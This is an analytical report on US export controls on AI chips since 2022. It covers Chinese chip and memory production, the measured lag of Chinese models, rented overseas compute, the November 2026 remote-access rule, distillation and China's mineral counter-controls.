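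Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of international sanctions on sender countries' innovation*, found that countries that impose sanctions file 0.17 percent fewer patents at home. The effect is tiny and does not appear among countries with large economies or high levels of innovation. This suggests that sanctions in general have not reduced American innovation much, though the result is an average over many countries and industries, and the loss could be larger in one industry that depends on sales to China.

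Non-American sellers seem to have gained some business in the chip industry. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found that American controls on exports to China reduced American chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. American companies may have earned some of the money from these equipment sales through their factories in Singapore. Chinese firms may also have bought some of the equipment early because they expected tighter controls. But if non-American equipment makers keep these customers, they will have more money for research and China will have more alternatives to American suppliers.

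## AI chip controls since 2022: Chinese chip production and the gap in models

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the main American controls on chipmaking equipment and restricted sales to China of the chips used to train AI models. It has since tightened and loosened the chip rules several times. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has repeatedly made weaker chips to comply with the rules.

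### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip that calculated about as fast but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. In October 2023 BIS removed the speed of data exchange from its criteria, so exporting the H800 to China also required a license. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about one-seventh of the H100's calculating speed but more memory, which made it poor at training models but good at running trained ones.

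| Date | US decision | Nvidia's main legal chip for China afterward |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts fast, well-connected AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Drops the link-speed test | H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | None |
| August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | H20, with few sales |
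| January 2026 | Considers licenses for the faster H200 case by case | H200, on paper |

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold chips because of the April 2025 decision. The January 2026 rule gives American customers priority and limits Nvidia's H200 shipments to China to half the number it sells in the United States, according to vc.ru's *Китайские компании при поддержке властей намерены увеличить выпуск передовых чипов*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, partly because the Chinese government was steering buyers toward domestic chips. At the end of May, BIS extended its license requirement to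 the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

On paper, the H200 decision relaxed the controls substantially. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that it cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's chips in a number format common in AI work has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the old gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the new one a little over two and a half. These gaps are per chip, and a buyer can partly make up for them by using more chips.

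### What China was already building

China's push to make its own chips began before these controls. Jin and colleagues note that technological self-reliance was a national priority in both the 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, and the 14th. The government had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the controls, the firm TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine and found a chip that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made with a 7-nanometer process. That process was more advanced than the limit the October rule tried to impose on Chinese factories.

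Earlier American controls may have caused some of this effort. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. But the ambition predates those controls too.

The 2022 controls probably did more to increase demand for Chinese chips than to strengthen China's ambition to make them. Chinese cloud companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with better software. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, and expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026. The controls protected China's young chip industry from foreign competition, but the Chinese government also pressed companies to buy domestic chips, so it is hard to say how much of the protection came from US policy.

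### Chip designs and shipments

According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei announced in September 2026 that it would launch its Ascend 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027, several months early. It would follow this with new generations in 2028 and 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last. Huawei also plans to link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster to make up for the weakness of each chip.

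Shipments are better evidence of what China can make. The Chinese news site Guancha counted about 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them, Huawei 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit 265,000 and the American company AMD 160,000. Nvidia's share is 55 percent by Guancha's count, well above Bernstein's 40 percent, so these figures are approximate.

The market researcher TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship about 83 percent more high-end AI chips in 2026 than in 2025 and to take nearly 90 percent of sales. China may still end up with fewer AI chips overall. By Guancha's count, Chinese companies shipped about 1.64 million in 2025. An 83 percent increase would bring that to 3 million. If that is 90 percent of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, a sixth smaller than in 2025. This calculation omits smuggled chips, and it is rough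 because TrendForce counts only high-end chips.

The Chinese chips are also weaker. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026 and expects revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. Part of the increase comes from higher prices. The price of the 950PR has risen by about 20 percent, and Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Huawei raised the price of the related 950DT by 60 percent because of a shortage of components. Huawei is trying to replace Nvidia, so it would have little reason to raise prices if it had plenty of chips.

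### Factories, memory and lithography

SMIC makes the 950PR with a 7-nanometer-class process. It plans to raise its output of advanced chips from about 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon disks from which chips are cut) a month in two years, and to 500,000 by 2030. A vc.ru summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei gives similar numbers but describes them as yearly output. Monthly output is more plausible, because 20,000 wafers a year would hardly cover Huawei's AI chips, let alone its phones. Experts Nikkei interviewed doubted that even the larger output would satisfy Chinese demand.

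The number of wafers also says little without the yield, the share of chips that work. In a common approximation, that share is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the chip. Suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimeter. About 82 percent of its phone chips will work if each covers 1 square centimeter, but only 30 percent of its AI chips will work if each covers 6. A factory with half as many defects would get 55 percent of the AI chips. SMIC can therefore supply a successful phone and still struggle with AI chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware reports that they are substantially lower than TSMC's at the same level.

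AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Chinese HBM production limits output in 2026 to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips the size of Huawei's 910C. This is an investor's estimate and may be far off. It could still be compatible with Huawei's target of 750,000, because Huawei says the 950PR uses a cheaper memory of its own design. Epoch AI also considers memory decisive, and thinks Huawei's compute could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

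In September 2026, the memory maker CXMT said it had begun mass production of a new generation of chips. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, presents this as part of a broad advance. The two products CXMT unveiled are of a type used mainly in phones and laptops. They suggest that the company is improving, but not that it can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

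Some chips counted as Chinese production may also have been made with stockpiled foreign parts. In 2025 TechInsights found processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix inside samples of Huawei's 910C. Huawei had obtained the processors through a middleman before TSMC stopped the sales. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many of the 812,000 chips it shipped in 2025 relied on such parts, or how many of the parts remain.

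Lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, is probably the hardest to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes each layer several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. According to vc.ru's summary, the Chinese government wants to make working chips with it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more likely. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with the technology until about 2019. China should be quicker because it knows the method works, but it is hard to predict from a prototype when a factory will be able to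 rely on the machine.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of innovation under pressure. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a strong model on 2,048 H800s in 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. Meta had used about eleven times as many chip-hours for a comparable model released five months earlier, with H100s, which have faster links between chips. DeepSeek's figures cover only the final training run, not the earlier research.

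DeepSeek explained some of its methods in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Because the H800's links to other chips were slow, DeepSeek's engineers limited how many machines each piece of text could be sent to and set aside part of every chip to manage communication. These methods were clearly a response to the American rule, and they mostly made up for a handicap it had created, since a developer with H100s would have needed them less.

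DeepSeek's other savings would help anyone who pays for chips. Its model uses only a small part of itself for each word, an approach Google researchers had developed years earlier, and does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that training costs were falling about fourfold a year anyway and that V3 was roughly on that trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls. Still, Meta's model was unusually expensive to compare with, so the elevenfold saving exaggerates DeepSeek's lead in efficiency.

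Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research as a whole shifted, relative to American research, toward ways of running and adapting models with less compute, as the theory of directed innovation predicts. However, the controls may not be the only cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after them, and researchers everywhere turned to large language models. Chinese universities and companies had fewer chips for this work than American ones, but some of that difference existed before the controls.

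More recent designs fit the idea that developers economize on whatever is scarcest. In written testimony to a House committee, the China analyst Kyle Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had redesigned the part of a model that keeps track of long texts so that it needs much less memory and calculation. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory for this as its predecessor. But memory was also expensive outside China in 2026, so American developers had a reason to make the same savings.

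The low prices of Chinese models are weaker evidence of efficiency than they seem. On cyberattack tasks that both models solved every time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But Opus was a much larger product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it. An American company not subject to the controls had therefore come close to the same efficiency. Prices also depend on profit margins, which a price war has pushed down in China.

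Chinese developers have said that a lack of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading American models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, and he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent at most. Such statements can help developers argue for more funding or looser rules, but they also reveal a weakness to customers. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the shortage leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new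 ideas and makes it harder to recruit people who work in the United States.

The controls seem to hinder training most. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to make its V4 model run well on Ascend chips, and it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Inc. Russia.

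### Why Chinese developers give their models away

Most leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A shortage of chips may be one reason, because a company with too few chips to serve users around the world can still attract users who run its model on their own chips. Jin and colleagues found that after major American policy decisions, Chinese developers copied and adapted open language-model software more often, and that this increase was much larger than the one among American developers. The average Chinese-linked project gained 0.143 extra copies a week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American-linked projects. These changes are small. Both governments had been encouraging open-source AI before the chip controls, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

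Chinese open models are widely used but have earned little money. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a count by Mozilla, a nonprofit that advocates open models. It found that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese open models. Companies with closed models took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, and Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. With less revenue, the Chinese firms can also afford fewer chips.

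### From a compute shortfall to a time lag

A state with less compute can usually still reach a given capability, only later, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute it takes. Suppose a leading developer reaches some capability today with an amount of compute C, and the amount needed falls by a factor of a every year. After t years it is C/aᵗ. A follower starts with 1/r as much compute as the leader used, and its compute grows by a factor of g every year. It reaches the capability when its compute equals the amount needed, which happens after

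t = log r / (log a + log g)

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year, a follower with one-ninth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model two years later. If the follower's compute also triples every year, the lag is one year. The table shows the lag in months for other cases.

| Compute shortfall | Algorithms 3×, compute fixed | Algorithms 3×, compute 3× | Algorithms 6×, compute fixed | Algorithms 6×, compute 3× |
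|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 9-fold | 24 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| 27-fold | 36 | 18 | 22 | 14 |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which is close to the threefold rate. The margin of error runs from about 1.8 to 5.3, so sixfold is slightly above it.

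Each tripling of the shortfall adds the same number of months to a state's delay. If algorithms and compute each improve threefold a year, a state whose shortfall rises from threefold to ninefold because of a control ends up a year behind. The control causes only six months of that delay, because the state would have been six months behind without it.

Faster progress also shortens the lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability, because the leader advances further each month. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he puts Moonshot's K3 model about six months behind the best closed models. He says that is fewer months than before, but with more progress in each.

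The formula assumes that the follower learns of each new algorithm as soon as the leader does. In the case with a ninefold shortfall and threefold growth, learning six months later raises the lag from 12 to 15 months. American developers now publish less about their methods than they used to, which should lengthen the part of the lag caused by learning of algorithms late.

### Measured gaps between models

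Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into. CAISI tested V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

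| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | just under 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
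| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Best open and closed models, task length | 4.4 |

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models two months older. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found a gap of eight months. Some of its tests were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, which left little room for either to do better. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

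Old or easy tests can make a large gap look small. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trail by only 3 percent. The estimate compares scores on one set of tests, 81.1 against 83.4, and cannot be converted into months. Only three of the top fifteen models on those tests were Chinese.

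The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked first in a user-voted comparison of web-page coding. But it solved only about 39 percent of the problems on a very hard mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

AISI found that the gap on hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. It warned that the narrowing might not continue, because two American models had made unusually large advances in April 2026. K3 was an early test of whether Chinese developers could make similar advances. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times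 on average, while K3 never did. By November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall gap could widen to nine months.

Some of this gap would exist without the controls, since American companies began with more money and experience. The Epoch AI average also starts in 2023, when Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought before the rules tightened. A seven-month gap is therefore compatible with the controls having delayed Chinese models by several months or hardly at all.

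### How a small model gap can coexist with a large compute gap

If algorithms and compute each improve threefold a year, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to a two- to fourfold shortfall in compute. Huawei makes less than one twenty-fifth as much AI compute as Nvidia. At those rates of improvement, a 25-fold shortfall would correspond to a lag of about 18 months, more than twice most of the measured gaps.

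Comparing developers instead of manufacturers removes much of the difference. Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone. They had 2.2 million new Nvidia chips in 2025, and they also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. No American developer has all of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Its estimates are older than the models discussed here, but they imply that OpenAI had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. That gives a lag of 9 to 13 months with threefold algorithmic progress and 7 to 10 months with sixfold progress, much closer to the measurements.

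Followers also save compute because they know what has already worked. A leader may run ten large experiments to find one good method, and a follower that reads about that method, or guesses it from the finished product, can skip the other nine. Some Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, though Interconnects, in its model analysis *GLM-5.3*, doubts that this is the main reason they keep up.

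The chip shortfall may show more clearly in how many people can use a model, which tests of a single model's ability don't measure. A model is trained once but uses compute every time it answers. Mozilla's recommended setup for running K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, so a country short of chips can have a model close to the best and still be unable to offer it to all the companies, laboratories and government agencies that want it.

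## Responses to AI controls: foreign data centers, retaliation and national AI programs

Chinese developers stay within months of their American competitors partly by using chips outside China. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but until November 2026 they could rent time on them in Malaysian data centers. The United States has since restricted that as well. China has responded with its own export controls, and governments that the chip controls never targeted have had to decide how much to rely on American technology.

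### Compute rented abroad

Renting grew as the controls tightened. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips while demand in China fell. In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending such chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether a rental counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice on cloud computing that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. Many companies concluded that renting was legal.

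The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the best-known estimate of how much AI compute China rents. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP expects remote access to provide about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the underlying numbers in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. By those numbers, the share for 2026 is slightly less than a quarter.

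*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the share in November 2026 at about a fifth. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. The table shows why the two figures are closer than they look.

| Estimate | Rented compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | China's total (millions) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 | 2.8 | over a third |
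| IFP, 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 | about 6 | about a fifth |
| IFP, 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% |

The rented amount for April and the total for November follow from ChinaTalk's other figures. All three estimates for 2026 put rented compute at around a million H100-equivalents, and they differ mainly in the number of chips inside China.

That total is very uncertain. One analyst, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up chip sales, smuggling reports, domestic production and rentals. Another, in a companion article, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the second analyst calculated that China needed at least 558,000 and then assumed that only 20 percent of its chips were in use at any moment. At 10 or 30 percent, the ends of the range he considered, the same method gives 5.6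 or 1.9 million. The agreement between the two articles therefore only weakly confirms either estimate. Cloud companies could settle much of the question, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that they don't share their figures with the public or, as far as its author knows, with the US government.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

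### Diverted chips

Diversion occurs when chips obtained for one country or customer end up with another that could not legally have bought them. It usually involves middlemen and false statements about the destination or end user. The Center for a New American Security estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or a main source of China's supply.

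Diversion and renting can also overlap. A middleman may mislead a supplier about who owns a data center and then rent its chips to a Chinese company, and a researcher could count those chips as either diverted or rented. Renting was easier for Chinese companies that only needed computing time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. If governments block remote access, some of the demand may move back to smuggling.

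### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Under its main test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

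Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. The limit therefore equals

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

DeepSeek trained V3, a successful 2024 model, on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster.

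The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's cluster among neighboring buildings. If a data center won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator also needs permission if it later starts using chips that are already abroad to serve a restricted customer above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

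A separate part of the rule requires a license for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. About 45 countries are subject to such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five new countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which gives American cloud companies there an advantage over local ones. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports.

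The rule's biggest gap is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which videos or products to show users. One company runs the two largest sites in Johor, and ChinaTalk reports that it earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer with a popular short-video platform. Chips that rank videos can also train models, so the rule's effect depends on how closely BIS checks how the chips are used. The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

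BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate renting. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. BIS now says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023. Data center operators who relied on the earlier advice may reasonably expect other American rules to change without warning.

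### The first weeks under the rule

Existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so the rule had forced few of them to stop by early December. Some companies acted sooner. The American company Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before BIS released the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, data centers in the region soon had more capacity than they could rent out.

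The rule also made it harder for foreign chip factories to supply Chinese designers without a license. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to several Chinese companies, including phone makers.

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developer Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November and was behind schedule by November 26. A source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. But the rule had been in force for only a week by November 26, so it probably explains little of the delay up to that date, unless a provider had cut Zhipu off early. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its foreign compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. The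 sources are anonymous, and both companies have an interest in persuading officials on either side that the rule is harmful.

ChinaTalk modeled China's compute supply to estimate the rule's longer-term effect. Every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would put China's frontier compute at the end of 2028 slightly more than a month behind where it would otherwise have been. If exemptions, licenses and evasion leave half of the renting in place, the delay would be five or six months.

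Models would be delayed less than compute. If China lost a third of its training compute, its shortfall would grow by a factor of 1.5. By the formula for a follower's lag, with algorithms and compute both improving threefold a year, that adds

log 1.5 / (log 3 + log 3) ≈ 0.18 years

or about two months. It adds about four months if China's compute stops growing. The loss would be larger in later years if China would otherwise have rented a growing share of its compute, as IFP expects.

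*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, compares two American policies. The first lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under the second, the United States strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales to China. The table shows the American compute base as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese companies.

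| American policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement roughly doubles the gap in 2027. By 2030 the gap depends at least as much on China's own factories as on enforcement, and those factories are partly a response to American policy. If strict enforcement leads China to spend more on them, or its developers to buy more from them, the outcome in the last column becomes more likely under that policy than under the first. Rhodium expects neither policy in pure form, because fear of Chinese retaliation and disputes within the White House create conflicting pressures.

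Developers were already preparing for the change. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei chips in 2027. Kyle Chan told Lin's interviewers that developers with experience of domestic hardware will have a head start. He expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

### Training on American models' outputs

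A developer that is short of compute can also learn from a competitor's stronger model through distillation. It sends that model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The competitor has already paid for the experiments that led to good answers, and the developer gets some of the benefit for the price of the queries. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

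American companies say this happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Lin reports that Anthropic announced further cases in September, and that OpenAI disrupted a similar effort and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says the improvements in its K3 model came from a new design, not from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

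*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that the American advantage in training compute, about 16-fold, should put Chinese models 13 months behind. They are about six and a half months behind, and IFP attributes roughly all of the difference to distillation. If IFP reached that figure by subtraction, it included everything else that helps a follower, including published research and knowing which methods have worked. Half of the expected lead would then be closer to an upper limit on distillation's effect than to a middle estimate.

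If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 450 times as many. Distilled answers can be far more useful per token than ordinary text, particularly if they show a model's reasoning, but they can't replace the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Chan likewise expects defenses against distillation to slow the updates between major releases, and limits on renting to slow the major releases themselves.

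Distillation doesn't help much with serving customers, because a copied skill takes as much compute to run as any other. American developers also have commercial reasons to emphasize distillation. Anthropic, which sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, has urged the government to tighten compute controls and act against distillation. Its defenses, such as hiding a model's full reasoning from users, may have had some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek was having trouble with such defenses by November.

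### China's counter-controls

China controls much of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need, and it has used this control more and more directly. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

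The magnets gave China the most leverage, because carmakers had small stocks and few other suppliers. That summer the United States lifted a recent ban on selling chip-design software to China and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the agreement over magnets. The Trump administration also had other reasons to allow the sales, including Nvidia's lobbying, so China's controls may have contributed to the decision without being enough to cause it alone.

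In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced rules that closely resembled American ones. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. The usual threshold in the American *de minimis* rule is 25 percent. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to license exports for use in advanced chips and in AI with military potential.

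Both sides soon suspended their new rules. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China suspended its October measures until November 10, 2026, but kept its April 2025 licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its affiliates rule until November 9, 2026, or later if it extended the suspension. A week after both suspensions were due to end, ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) still described a fragile trade truce between the two countries.

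China's retaliation therefore won relief from measures that the United States had just imposed, but the main limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in place. The retaliation may have had a larger effect on controls that Washington considered and postponed. When reporters asked in November 2026 why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict a company under investigation for diversion, Trump suggested that the department may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. Such restraint is hard to measure because a control that officials never impose leaves little public record. In this case, the restraint ended when the administration issued the remote access rule on the day Trump left for another meeting with Xi (bdnews24, 2026).

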